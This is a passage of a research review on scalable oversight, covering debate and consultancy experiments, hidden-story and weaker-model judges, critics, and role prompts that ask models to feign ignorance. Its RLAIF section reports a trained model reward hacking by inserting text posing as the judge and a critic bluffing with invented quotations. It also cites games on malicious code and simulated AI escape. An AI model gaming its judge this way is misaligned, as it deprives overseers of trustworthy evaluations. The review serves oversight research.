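The studies also used different comparisons. Parrish and colleagues asked whether arguments help a judge who already has well-chosen extracts. Michael and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, and Khan and colleagues also compared it with a judge who had no help. Khan and colleagues' model judge became more accurate when they removed the arguments and left only the quotations, and less accurate when they did the reverse. This agrees with Parrish and colleagues' result, since extracts helped and adding arguments to them did not. The human judges may have worked in a similar way, since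 81% of the 16 who answered a feedback form said they relied mostly on quotations.

Debaters are still needed to find the quotations, and each has a reason to look for the passage that undermines the other side's case. In Khan and colleagues' consultancies, the most common cause of wrong verdicts, present in 74% of those verdicts, was that the judge could not get the decisive evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In this design, then, debate seems to help mainly by getting the right facts to the judge, and much less by helping her reason about them.

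A direct test would give the same debates to judges with and without the story. Parrish and colleagues came close in the pilot for their two-turn study, where judges answered first without the story and then with it, but they used the pilot to set time limits and choose judges. Without a direct test, some of the change could also come from other differences between the studies, such as the debaters' skill and the judges' effort.

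### When the judge can check a few facts

A real overseer will often be able to check only some of an AI system's claims. A small experiment with fictional worlds tested how well a judge does in this position. The experimenter used Claude Opus 4.6 to write page-long descriptions of three imaginary continents and prepared 106 questions that required combining several facts about them. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters, read the descriptions and debated each question three times, for 318 debates in total.

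The judge was either the same model or a smaller one with 8 billion parameters, and it never saw the descriptions. It could ask a limited number of yes/no questions to an "oracle", another copy of the larger model that had the text. For example, the judge could ask whether the text supported a certain claim, and the oracle could answer yes, no, or that the text did not address it.

| Questions allowed | Dishonest debater's wins, larger judge | Dishonest debater's wins, smaller judge |
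|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | not tested |

On average, both judges did worse when they could check a little with the oracle than when they could check nothing. The experimenter read the debates that a judge got right without the oracle and wrong with it. The larger judge's most common problem was that the oracle rejected something true. In one case, the honest side had claimed a penalty was paid without dispute. The penalty was paid, according to the text, which mentioned no dispute, but the oracle answered "no" instead of "not addressed", and the judge came to doubt the honest case. The smaller judge more often checked a true but irrelevant claim by the dishonest debater, then took the confirmation as a reason to believe the rest.

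These results are tentative because they come from only three worlds and one debating model, and the figure for 20 questions comes from 39 debates. When the larger judge could ask one question, its errors rose from about 6 to 28 of the 318 debates, which is hard to attribute to chance, but the smaller judge's rose only from about 59 to 68. A better oracle would also have prevented many of the larger judge's mistakes.

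The larger judge was also right 98% of the time without being able to verify anything. This is odd because Khan and colleagues had warned that without verified evidence, a dishonest debater could make up a story in which the wrong answer is right. The judge may have been able to identify the correct answer from the answers alone. In the sample question that the experimenter published, the correct answer includes specific figures and the wrong one is vaguer. A direct-answering score would have shown whether the judge could tell them apart without any debate. A judge that is already right 98% of the time can also gain at most two percentage points from checking.

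Still, restoring a small part of the missing information seems to have lowered the judge's accuracy in this experiment, even though restoring all of it would probably have helped. A restoration test should therefore try several levels of access.

With no questions allowed, neither judge could check anything, yet the smaller one picked the wrong side almost ten times as often. The hidden text cannot explain that difference, because neither judge saw it. Khan and colleagues similarly found that stronger models judged the same debates more accurately. Hiding a text gives every judge the same knowledge gap without making them reason equally well.

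### What a hidden story can stand for

A few quotations can supply the facts a blind judge lacks. In the human debates that Michael and colleagues ran, the debaters revealed an average of 3.5% of the story, slightly under 1,000 characters. With those quotations and the debaters' arguments, judges came within 8.5 points of the estimated ceiling. A program can check that the quotations are genuine, and because the story is fiction, its text determines what happens in the plot.

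In some real oversight problems, the overseer can't read the source either. Suppose an AI system has read 50,000 pages of company records and reports that a supplier broke its contract. The overseer will never read the records, but two debaters could show her the clause and the three emails that matter. The hidden-source results are encouraging for cases like this one, although they may not hold at that scale. Khan and colleagues leave open whether their approach would extend to questions that need much more evidence, such as a scientific question that debaters argue by citing published papers. Papers also contradict one another, and an accurate quotation from one can still state something false.

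Much of what experts know is not written down in any passage they could quote. A radiologist who has seen thousands of scans may suspect a tumour because one looks slightly wrong. If a colleague disagrees, neither can settle the matter by quoting a sentence. Michael and colleagues say that debate might fail to bring out this kind of intuition and "know-how", because the debaters may be unable to explain it briefly or at all. Khan and colleagues make the same point about knowledge that a model has absorbed in training and cannot cite.

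A discovery is harder still, because if an AI system notices a pattern in biology that no human has described, a quotation tool has no trusted text to search. Michael and colleagues suggest that debaters on unsettled scientific questions might propose experiments for the judge to carry out. That could work, but running an experiment would take the judge far longer than reading a quotation, and she would need to understand the result.

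Even the short stories show signs of this limit. Khan and colleagues found that in 26% of the debates human judges got wrong, the correct answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations, and in 14% it required large inferences or guesses beyond the text. They don't give the same figures for debates that judges got right, so we can't say how much more often such questions led to mistakes.

A defender of the design can reply that its narrowness makes its results easy to interpret. Khan and colleagues had earlier tried debate with GPT-4 in every role, on ten benchmarks where nothing was hidden, and it did worse than simpler methods on nine of them. Debate also did not help when Claude 2 judged GPT-4 debaters. These failures had several possible causes. The judge could ignore the debate and rely on its own knowledge, it might be bad at weighing arguments, and debaters assigned a wrong answer often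 conceded. On GPQA, the debaters seemed to know too little to make a good case. A blind judge has no knowledge of its own to rely on, and a long story gives both sides plenty of material. If the judge's accuracy rises from 48% to 76%, the information must have come from the debate.

This reply is a good reason to keep using the design for questions about missing facts, but it applies less well to the mistakes judges still made. In 38% of the debates that Michael and colleagues' judges got wrong, they had missed a clear argument by the honest debater, and in 25% they had stopped after a single round. These look like lapses of attention, and the penalty for each extra round may have encouraged them. Even when an experiment carefully isolates a lack of knowledge, the judge can therefore also be slightly short of time. An experimenter could measure this effect by removing the penalty for some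 judges.

The reply also does not remove a selection effect. Khan and colleagues recommend hiding the text partly because debate had failed to help in the other settings they tried, and they report those failures. Kenton and colleagues extended the design to other tasks and got mixed results where nothing was hidden. A reader who sees only the figures of 76% and 88% will get too favourable an impression of debate in general.

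## Using a weaker model as the judge

A smaller language model is already worse than the model it judges, so researchers don't have to hide anything from it, as they must to make a good reader ignorant. Using a smaller model as the non-expert in a sandwiching experiment is called artificial sandwiching, an idea that dates from 2022. Its main attraction was speed, because a researcher can try out a new protocol in a few hours, whereas an experiment with people usually takes several weeks to set up.

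Two early examples weaken the judge in different ways. In one, a small dialogue model judges a debate between two more capable models on exam questions. In the other, the judge can read only a short stretch of a long document at a time and must question a model that can read all of it. The small model probably knows less and reasons worse than the debaters. The short-context model may reason as well as the model it questions and be limited only by how much text it can read at once.

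### When the best policy is to trust

If two models have the same goal and differ only in ability, the weaker one can easily score well as a judge by asking the stronger one for the answer and accepting it, which would teach researchers nothing about oversight. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) illustrates this problem with a thought experiment called OpenTrust, in which the stronger model picks an answer and the judge always believes it. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet could choose which answer to defend on a sample of grade-school maths problems, it chose the correct one over 90% of the time. A judge following OpenTrust would therefore be more than 90% accurate on these problems without providing any oversight.

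Debate avoids the problem by making one debater argue for the wrong answer. Other protocols need an adviser with a planted fault. One suggestion was a strong chess program that occasionally recommends a losing move that only a good player would notice. A weak player who consults it has to work out when to follow its advice.

Kenton and colleagues let the stronger model choose which answer to defend. The model, Gemini Pro 1.5, chose the correct answer on 88% of questions where the judge could not see the source article, 84% of text questions where nothing was hidden, and 71% of questions with images. In open consultancy, where the model defends its choice unopposed, judges did well when it had chosen correctly and badly when it had not. In open debate, where a second model argues for the other answer, judges caught far more of the wrong choices but also rejected more of the right ones. Judges'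 overall accuracy was mostly no higher in open debate than in open consultancy, and often lower.

Overall accuracy is misleading here, as an invented example shows. Suppose the stronger model is right 84% of the time. A judge that accepts every answer scores 84%. A judge that catches half the wrong answers and mistakenly rejects a tenth of the right ones scores slightly lower, at 83.6%, even though it is the only one of the two that oversees the stronger model at all. Experimenters should at least report the judge's accuracy separately for the questions that the stronger model got wrong.

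Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues propose a different measure, the agent score difference. Let p₁ be the probability that the judge gives to the true answer after a model has argued for it, and p₀ the probability that the judge gives to the false answer after a model has argued for that. The score is log p₁ − log p₀. If p₁ is 0.8 and p₀ is 0.6, the score is about 0.29. OpenTrust scores zero because the judge believes the model completely in both cases, so the model gains nothing by telling the truth.

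### What a smaller model lacks

A smaller model usually has both less I and less R in A(I, R, T). It retains fewer facts from training and makes more mistakes when one step depends on another. How much each contributes to a low score depends on the questions, and researchers rarely measure it.

A weaker model isn't short of time, though. It can read a 5,000-word story in seconds and judge 500 debates without getting bored, so it is a poor stand-in for a hurried evaluator with many outputs left to rate, unless the experimenter limits its effort in some other way.

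Model judges also have faults that fall outside the three gaps. Khan and colleagues' model judge was too ready to believe lone consultants. Kenton and colleagues found that their judges often favoured an answer because of its position, first or second, and did so more in debates than in other protocols. Randomising the order stops this bias from favouring the correct answer, but the judge's verdict still depends partly on an order that has no bearing on which answer is correct.

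A weak judge can lack knowledge that the debater has even when the experimenter hides nothing. Kenton and colleagues describe such tasks as having no "information asymmetry", and attribute the difference between judge and debater to capability and skill. But on a question about which enzyme a drug blocks, only the larger model may have learned the answer. A weak judge's errors on MMLU, a test of college-level subjects, could therefore come from missing knowledge or poor reasoning. Errors on PrOntoQA, a set of artificial logic puzzles, are more likely to come from poor reasoning, because each puzzle supplies its own premises.

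### Nine tasks and four judges

Kenton and colleagues ran the largest early test of weaker models as judges. They took 128 questions from each of nine tasks and reduced every question to two answers. In three tasks, the debaters could read a text that the judge could not: a QuALITY story, a short BoolQ passage, or an explanation of the answer to a GPQA question. Five tasks had no such text: MMLU, PrOntoQA, GPQA without the explanation, a set of grade-school maths problems, and TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. The ninth used images that both the judge and the debaters could see.

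Gemini Pro 1.5 played the debaters throughout the main experiment. The judges, from weakest to strongest, were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 (roughly equal), and Gemini Pro 1.5 itself. Debate beat consultancy on both the text tasks and the image task, but how it compared with direct answering depended on the judge.

| Judge | Debate against direct answering, article hidden | Debate against direct answering, nothing hidden |
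|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No clear difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Better | Worse |

On the image task, where only Gemini Pro 1.5 could judge, debate and direct answering did not clearly differ (p = 0.11).

When nothing was hidden, Gemini Pro 1.5 was judging copies of itself, so there was no gap between judge and debaters for debate to make up. Gemma 7B was probably too weak to learn much from the exchange. Kenton and colleagues therefore give most weight to the two judges in between, and conclude that debate gave them little or no benefit. The one positive result had a p-value of 0.037, which would not be significant after the usual correction for multiple comparisons, since four judges were tested.

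The tasks with articles also include a restoration test, in which the judge gets the missing facts back by reading the article. Every judge did best with the article, even Gemma 7B, the weakest, which gained nothing from debate. Gemma 7B could therefore use the missing facts, but not in the form the debaters supplied. On GPQA, restoration supplies some of the reasoning as well as the facts, because a text that explains the answer contains both.

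Letting the judges reason step by step before answering tended to make them less accurate. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a weak judge's own reasoning led it to disregard better reasoning from the debaters. If so, these judges were not limited by too little room to think. Models from 2024 were trained much less than current ones to reason before answering, so the test needs repeating with any new judge.

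Most other changes made little difference. Three rounds of debate were no better than one, worked examples did not significantly help the judge, and picking the most persuasive of four arguments did not noticeably raise accuracy. Kenton and colleagues also compared five debaters of differing strength. On tasks with a hidden article, judges were somewhat more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, perhaps because they relied on the debaters for information. The other text tasks showed no clear trend. Debate may also have done poorly because developers train and select models for answering questions directly, so a model may have had very little training in weighing two sides. Fine-tuning a judge on debates would test this explanation.

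A small replication on grade-school maths gave similar results. It distinguished a reasoning gap from an information gap, its term for a setup in which only the debaters can read a text. The experimenters generated 100 wrong answers with plausible working and had four judges, from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4o, assess single-turn debates among seven models. Debate did slightly better than consultancy but did not consistently beat direct answering, and more persuasive debaters did not make the judges more accurate. The "reasoning gap" label fits this task better than it fits most others, since a problem about apples and prices requires almost no outside facts. But a judge such as GPT-4o could presumably solve most of the problems alone, which left little room for debate to improve its accuracy.

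### When a critic helps a judge who can see everything

More recent work has found larger benefits when nothing is hidden from the judge. Elasky and colleagues asked weaker models to decide whether a stronger model's answer was correct, as a judge must do when supplying rewards for training. The judge saw the whole problem and the proposed answer. The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which the solver must work out a rule from a few example grids and apply it to a new one.

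In their version of debate, the proposer defends its own answer and a critic, played by the same model, says whether it agrees. The baseline, open consultancy, has the same proposer but no critic. They score judges by macro-F1, which combines the share of right answers the judge recognises with how often the judge is correct when it calls an answer right. It does the same for wrong answers and averages the two results. A judge that approves every answer scores badly even if most answers are right.

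| Stronger model / judge | Task | Problems each solves alone | Change in macro-F1 with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% / 65.2% | +14.0 points |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% / 59.0% | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% / 52.0% | −0.2 (not significant) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% / 12.5% | +14.0 |
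| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% / 28.8% | +15.7 |

The first gain shrank to 7.3 points when the judge had a simpler prompt, and Elasky and colleagues treat that as the safer estimate.

Gemini 3 Flash could solve only one puzzle in eight, even with every fact in front of it, but a critic still greatly improved its judging. This is better evidence that criticism can make up for weak reasoning than anything from the hidden-story experiments. The critic probably helped because checking one specific objection is much easier than solving the puzzle. A critic may point to a grid that the proposed rule gets wrong, or give an input on which a program fails, and the judge then has to work through only that case. In the three pairings where the critic helped, judges approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers and rejected about as many right answers as before.

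Elasky and colleagues suggest that a judge gains from a critic only if the critic is better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims. In the two pairings without a gain, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly stopped checking. Among its correct verdicts, gpt-oss-20B worked through the problem itself in 82% of cases under consultancy but only 31% with a critic. The judge's own solve rate does not explain which pairings gained, since gpt-oss-20B solved 59% of its problems and gained nothing from the critic.

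This drop may be partly a failure of attention rather than simply a reasoning gap. The same judge could evidently check answers, because it usually did so when there was no critic. With a critic, it behaved more like a person skimming a document that a colleague has already marked up. An experimenter could test this explanation by supplying criticism from a much better critic, requiring the judge to check every claim, and seeing whether its score rose.

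Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and the three that gained were also the most capable. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) adds a mathematics setting and describes the pattern more simply, as a benefit that appears once the judge's capability passes a threshold. The experiments do not show whether general capability matters or the narrower habit of checking.

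A commenter on *When does debate help a weak judge?* objected that this protocol sounds like a "scaffolded grader" rather than adversarial debate, since the critic is free to agree. The reply conceded that it is not adversarial. That limits what the result can show about oversight. A critic that tries to be accurate helps the judge, but a judge facing a superhuman system may not be able to assume that its critic is trying to help. Later rounds of argument, where rebuttal might have mattered, also made little difference, as judges who saw only the critic's opening statement gave the same verdict in 94–99% of cases.

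### Training against a weak judge

Judging is harder when the stronger model learns from the judge's verdicts. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model's judgements replace human ratings as the reward. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* studied this with competition-style maths problems. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about 66% of the problems itself and did not change during training. The model being trained was of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class. It started out solving slightly fewer problems than the judge could, but soon overtook it.

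Without a critic, the trained model's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. The model learned to insert comments in which it posed as the judge, and about 90% of its answers contained them by the time training was 30% complete. Meanwhile, the judge's replies shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and its checking became more superficial. The judge's weights were frozen, so its knowledge and underlying ability had not changed. The model in training had apparently found answers that made the judge do less work, which created something like a time gap that did not exist at the start.

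The alternative was to train the same model as both solver and critic, rewarding the critic whenever the judge rejected a solution. The judge's verdicts then stayed reliable for much longer. The solver's best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the true answers. Debate therefore produced a modest gain of about two percentage points, or 45% of the difference between training without a critic and training on the true answers. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* puts more weight on accuracy staying near its peak, because developers without an answer key would not know when to stop training.

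The critic learned to exploit the judge too. In early runs with no length limit, it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, so the researchers limited its criticisms to 150 words or fewer. In a separate training experiment, where Llama 3.1 8B judged solutions to easier maths problems, the critic learned to attack every solution in harsh, emotive language, and the judge rejected more and more correct ones. The solver still improved, so a model can get better in training even as its judge becomes less accurate.

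### Weakening one thing at a time

Replacing a large judge model with a small one changes both the facts available to the judge and the quality of its reasoning. Researchers can get a cleaner comparison by keeping the same model and taking something away from it. This limit works without the model having to follow an instruction to play a less able role.

Thinking is the easiest thing to remove from a judge. In one experiment, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* turned off the judge's private reasoning and limited its replies to fewer than fifty words. The judge kept the same weights, so it had the same stored facts and trained skills, but it had almost no room to reason. The paper calls this a weaker judge, but by the definitions used here it has a time gap.

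The extra limit changed which protocol worked best. Letting the solver answer its critic did not help with the ordinary judge, but with the restricted judge it added to the benefit of having a critic. The critic and rebuttal together brought the solver nearly to the accuracy it reached under the ordinary judge with a critic alone. In the transcripts, however, the critic often bluffed by inventing quotations from the solution or claiming that the solver had misread the question, and the restricted judge was easily swayed. When the solver could reply, the judge went back to examining the mathematics.

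Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* restricted its judges even more severely, to a single-token verdict, mainly because this gives a finely graded score and takes little compute. The researchers generated 50 answers to each question and selected those the judge preferred, which imitates some of the pressure of training without training a model. On programming problems, selecting harder for the judge's approval made the answers worse, but adding a critic reversed this. On puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, an easier predecessor of ARC-AGI-2, selection by the judge alone raised accuracy by about 20 points. Giving the solver as many extra thinking tokens as a debate uses helped less than debate on both of these tasks, but more than debate on formal proofs. The main results rest on 28 questions. The researchers didn't test the same judge with room to think, so their results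 can't show how much the restriction itself hurt performance.

That comparison is necessary because some models perform nearly as well without thinking. A thinking limit would not have weakened the judges that Kenton and colleagues used in 2024 at all. It also differs from a time limit on a person, who would skip most of a long text if given 90 seconds. A model with no thinking tokens still processes every word and only has fewer steps in which to reason about it.

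A judge can also be made weaker by denying it tools. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues gave a calculator to some of their debaters but not to their judge, GPT-4o-mini, and tested them on 100 grade-school maths problems. On a version of their score that runs from −2 to 2, the judge scored 1.24 alone, between 1.37 and 1.42 after a debate, and below 0.4 in consultancy. Converted to average confidence in the right answer, the score is about 81% for the judge alone and about 85% for debates in which both sides speak at once.

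The missing calculator probably had little to do with the result. The experimenters had another model write the wrong answers and told it to avoid arithmetic errors, since debaters with calculators would not plausibly make them. It was told to make conceptual errors instead, such as subtracting the wrong quantity, which a calculator does not help a judge spot. The experimenters also did not test a judge with a calculator, and most of the debaters were more capable models than the judge. To isolate a tool's effect, an experimenter needs to test the same judge with and without it, on questions where it matters. The kind of gap this creates depends on the tool, since a judge without a search engine lacks facts, while one without a calculator mostly needs more time.

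Limits on what the judge can read also come in two kinds. A judge who is given only the first ten pages of a document has a knowledge gap. A judge who may open any ten pages has something closer to a time gap, because she could in principle find the right page. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* uses a strict version of the first kind, in which the judge sees only small sections of an image that the competing agents select. Every protocol reveals the same amount of the image. The researchers also train the judge on the agents' actual behaviour until it judges about as well as its capacity allows, which makes it less likely that a low score comes from poor judging rather than the restricted view.

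### What a gap in ratings leaves out

Researchers who compare many judges often want a single number for how much weaker each one is than the model it oversees. Engels and colleagues use the difference between the two models' Elo ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two models and vote for the one they prefer. A model that wins more votes gets a higher rating. Voters may reward a pleasant style as well as knowledge or reasoning, so the rating is a rough measure even of general ability.

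Engels and colleagues estimate that, with a gap of 400 points, oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time in debate, 13.5% in the social deduction game Mafia, 10.0% when the overseer looks for malicious code, and 9.4% in a simulated attempt by an AI to escape its developer. These figures assume that a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next, and so on, with the best number of steps for each game. Their models ranged from 1,103 to 1,377 points, a spread of 274, so the estimates for a 400-point gap extend the fitted lines beyond any pair they tested.

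Elasky and colleagues correctly cite debate's 51.7% as the highest of the four figures, but the ranking means little because the games differ in how often chance alone succeeds. A judge who picks a side at random is right half the time in a debate, so 51.7% is barely better than guessing. A random player almost never wins the other games.

The debate ratings also mix a gap in information with a gap in ability. Engels and colleagues followed Kenton and colleagues in withholding the articles from the judge, so on the QuALITY questions every judge was missing the same text as well as whatever ability it lacked. A stronger judge's higher rating on these questions shows that it makes better use of what debaters say, but this advantage may not carry over to questions where it can see everything.

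A rating can also rise for an unexpected reason. In the malicious-code game, Engels and colleagues found that stronger attackers won more often because they more often produced malicious code that worked. The overseer was just as likely to notice working malicious code from a stronger model as from a weaker one. An overseer facing stronger attackers would therefore need no extra skill at detection, though the ratings alone would suggest otherwise.

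### Judges that share the debaters' mistakes

A judge trained on much the same text as the model it judges may have learned the same falsehoods. Suppose a strong model gets 10% of questions wrong and its judge, answering alone, gets 30% wrong. With that same error rate, the judge would correctly answer about 70% of the questions the strong model gets wrong if their mistakes are unrelated, but none of them if it is wrong wherever the strong model is.

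The open consultancy results may be an example of this, since judges did badly on exactly those questions where the stronger model had chosen wrongly. Kenton and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, that those questions were harder than average, and their data cannot separate the two. Judges from a different developer would help, but in all five pairings that Elasky and colleagues tested, both models came from the same developer. In the 2024 experiment, GPT-3.5 was the only judge not made by Google and the only one that gained from debate when nothing was hidden. One judge is too few to support a conclusion, but the comparison would take few resources to repeat.

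Some evidence suggests that model judges favour debaters from their own model family. In the grade-school maths replication, the GPT-3.5 judge sided most often with GPT-3.5 as a debater, the Llama 2 7B judge sided most often with the larger Llama model, and both Llama judges ranked GPT-4o last. Kenton and colleagues noticed that Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5 lower than its abilities would suggest. These results show shared preferences for certain arguments rather than shared factual errors, but either could make a model judge differently from a human. We can't say in advance whether a human or a model would judge better. A person might catch a factual error that both models share, or might lose track of an argument that a related model follows easily. Carro and colleagues found that human and model judges responded differently to debate.

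One reply is that a weaker model may be the real overseer. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* argues that developers could plausibly use each generation of models to judge the next. In that case, the judge in the experiment is the kind of overseer developers would use, including its shared training data, and a human judge would be less realistic. This is a good defence of experiments on RLAIF, but not of experiments that use a model to learn about people.

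The more general reply is that weaker models are cheap to use as judges, so researchers can run many more trials. With 128 questions, an accuracy of 70% has a margin of error of about 8 points, which is larger than many of the effects in dispute. With nine times as many questions, the margin falls below 3 points. Researchers can also vary the number of rounds, the length of arguments and the strength of the debaters, and discard the protocols that fail. But extra trials reduce only errors due to chance, not errors caused by a false belief that the judge shares with the debaters.

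Judging is sometimes only a small part of an experiment's cost. Arcadia Alignment spent about $500 per question on generating answers, criticisms and rebuttals, and about $3 on judging them. At those prices, paying people to judge a small sample of the same transcripts would add little to the total cost and would show whether they make the same mistakes as the model.

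## Telling a capable model to act ignorant

A researcher can also tell a capable model to judge as a novice would. Feigned ignorance is convenient because one sentence can set the same model to judge at any level, from a child's to a professor's, without hiding text or training the model. But the sentence changes none of the inputs in A(I, R, T). The model keeps every fact it learned in training, all its skill at inference and as much room to think as before. A gap appears only if the model doesn't use all of these. Capability leakage occurs when the model shows an ability that its role should lack.

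*Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) gives a reason to expect leakage. A model cannot "unknow" a method it has learned, such as algebra, so the method keeps shaping its attempts to reason like a child who has never studied it.

### School roles and exam questions

*When a Kindergartener Solves Calculus* measures leakage with RoleCapBench, a set of 1,568 four-option questions from real school exams, split equally among elementary, intermediate, high-school and A-level (British pre-university) material. The researchers assigned six roles, from kindergartener to university teacher, to three small open models, Gemma-4-E4B, Qwen3.5-4B and OLMo-3-7B, and counted how often each model correctly answered questions above its role's level. Every question is above a kindergartener's level, while only the A-level ones are above a high-school student's.

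With a plain prompt such as "You are a kindergarten student", the models correctly answered between 81% and 90% of the questions above the role's level. Their overall accuracy stayed within a percentage point of their accuracy with no role.

One of Qwen's answers shows that the instruction did change the model's tone. Told to act as a kindergartener, Qwen had to find a factor of x⁴ − x³ − 11x² + 5x + 30. Its reasoning included the possibility that a real child might say "I don't know", but ended with a plan to give the correct answer in a childlike voice. It tried numbers until x = −2 gave zero, then described x + 2 as the puzzle piece that fitted.

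The researchers also tried stricter prompts, which lowered above-role accuracy in two of the three models.

| Instruction | Gemma | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role only | 84.4% | 89.8% | 81.1% |
| Guess at random beyond the role's level | 66.7% | 73.3% | 78.6% |
| Use no knowledge beyond the role | 51.9% | 65.1% | 80.5% |
| Answer "idk" beyond the role's level | 37.2% | 43.4% | 80.2% |
| Strict rules, plus a reminder written into the model's reasoning | 49.8% | 52.7% | 24.9% |

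After reading some of the transcripts, the researchers suspected that OLMo rarely recalled its role while reasoning. If so, a stricter rule about the role would have no effect. Qwen did consider its role, as the polynomial answer shows, so a clearer rule could change what it did next. To make OLMo consider its role, the researchers wrote the opening words of its reasoning themselves. OLMo's accuracy on questions above its role fell to 24.9%, but its accuracy on questions within the role also fell, from 88.1% to 51.1%. The opening words included a statement that the model could not do questions beyond its role and would not try to understand them, so we can't tell how much of the fall came from the reminder and how much from the suggestion to give up.

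The "idk" prompt produced the lowest scores for Gemma and Qwen, but much of the drop presumably comes from refusals to answer, because the grading program accepted only the letters A to D and counted "idk" as wrong. A novice who has to choose makes mistakes instead, such as picking the option that sounds right or believing the more fluent argument. Oversight experiments need those mistakes to show which arguments mislead a weak judge and which protocols prevent it, and a judge that abstains can't be misled. The prompt also requires the model to recognise which questions are too hard for its role, and real novices are often bad at that.

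A model that obeyed the prompt to guess at random would at least have chosen an answer, and would have scored about 25% on above-role questions. The models tested scored between 67% and 79%. Gemma's score is consistent with guessing on about 30% of those questions and solving the rest as usual, and OLMo's with guessing on fewer than 5%.

### Simulated fifth-graders and a memory limit

RoleCapBench takes the level of each role from school curricula, without testing any pupils. *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (Balog and Bakken, 2026) compared models with real children, using 71,789 answers to reading comprehension questions from 2,359 Norwegian pupils aged 8 to 11. The models had to match one half of the pupils, who averaged 68.7%. The other half averaged 66.1%, which shows how closely one group of real pupils matches another.

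The researchers told six models to answer as a typical 10- or 11-year-old in Norway and added that the student might not always be right. The models' average scores ranged from 95.6% to 98.5%. Translating the prompt into Norwegian made almost no difference for the two models tested. Within each company's range, the stronger model matched the pupils less closely: GPT-5.4 scored 97.4% to GPT-4o-mini's 95.8%, and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 98.5% to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's 97.2%. A model that mostly ignores the instruction will score according to its own reading ability, so stronger readers will imitate the pupils less accurately.

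Balog and Bakken also told two models to act as below-average readers who get about two questions in three right. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite came within 7.3 points of the pupils' average, but Llama 3.3 70B's score barely changed.

Their remedy does not rely on the model to act ignorant. The model reads the passage and writes down at most four statements from it. The researchers then remove the passage, and the model answers every question from those statements alone. They took the limit of four from psychological research on how much people can hold in mind and did not tune it to the pupils' answers. In another version, the model sees the question before it searches the passage and may keep only two statements.

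| Model | Points from pupils' average, role prompt only | With four statements | With two statements chosen for the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 27.9 | 3.7 | 23.8 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 26.9 | 12.4 | 23.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.1 | 9.6 | 22.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 28.7 | 12.9 | 27.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 28.5 | 3.1 | 23.8 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 29.8 | 9.1 | 28.1 |

The four-statement limit brought every model much closer to the pupils. The two-statement version had little effect, probably because a capable reader who knows the question can keep exactly what it needs. The choice of which four statements to keep hardly mattered, since the results were about as good when the model listed twelve and the researchers kept four at random.

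This procedure imitates a limit on attention, which belongs to T. The reader had the whole passage but could not hold all of it in mind. The model does not have to pretend, because it no longer has the passage when it answers, but its reasoning does not change. Balog and Bakken acknowledge that a capable model chooses the statements and paraphrases them accurately, whereas a child may misread the passage or remember an irrelevant detail. They claim only that limiting the amount of information makes the scores more realistic. The fit was much closer on questions where pupils only had to locate information. Llama was 2.0 points from the pupils' average on those questions, compared with 16.7 on questions that required interpretation or evaluation, although only 82 of the 750 questions were of that kind.

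Even with the limit, the models and the pupils found different questions hard. When the pupils were split into two halves, the success rates of the halves on each question had a correlation of 0.90, where 1 is a perfect match. The correlation between models and pupils was only 0.22 to 0.38 with four statements and 0.29 to 0.46 with two. Random guessing had a correlation of 0.41 with the pupils, presumably because a guess succeeds more often on true-or-false questions than on those with several boxes to tick, which pupils also found hardest. If such a model served as the judge in an experiment, it might be wrong as often as a novice but on different questions.

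### Characters who repeat what they could not hear

A less demanding instruction is to leave out a particular fact without reasoning any worse. People also find it hard to set aside what they know, a difficulty psychologists call the curse of knowledge. Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, tested models for it with short scenes. In one kind, a character is present while somebody speaks a language he doesn't know, or English that he can't hear. The model playing the character receives the words and a note of what he can hear or understand. A companion then asks him what was said.

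Each scene has a twin that differs only in the hidden fact, such as where someone left a wallet. Zhang subtracts the share of replies that name the twin's fact from the share that name the scene's own fact, so lucky guesses cancel out. A score of 100 points would mean every reply revealed the hidden fact.

Eleven open models averaged 67 points for speech the character could not understand and 72 for speech he could not hear. Gemma-4-31B, for example, summarised a conversation its character had not heard as "Some drunken rambling about losing a glove in a sewer". The models failed to keep to the language restriction even though most could state it. When Zhang asked separately whether the character could understand the foreign speech, ten of the eleven answered correctly in at least 87% of scenes.

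The leaked facts also affected choices, which brings this experiment closer to judging. Four of the models had to choose where their character would search. Changing the place given in the hidden fact raised the share of choices for the new place by 49 to 63 percentage points.

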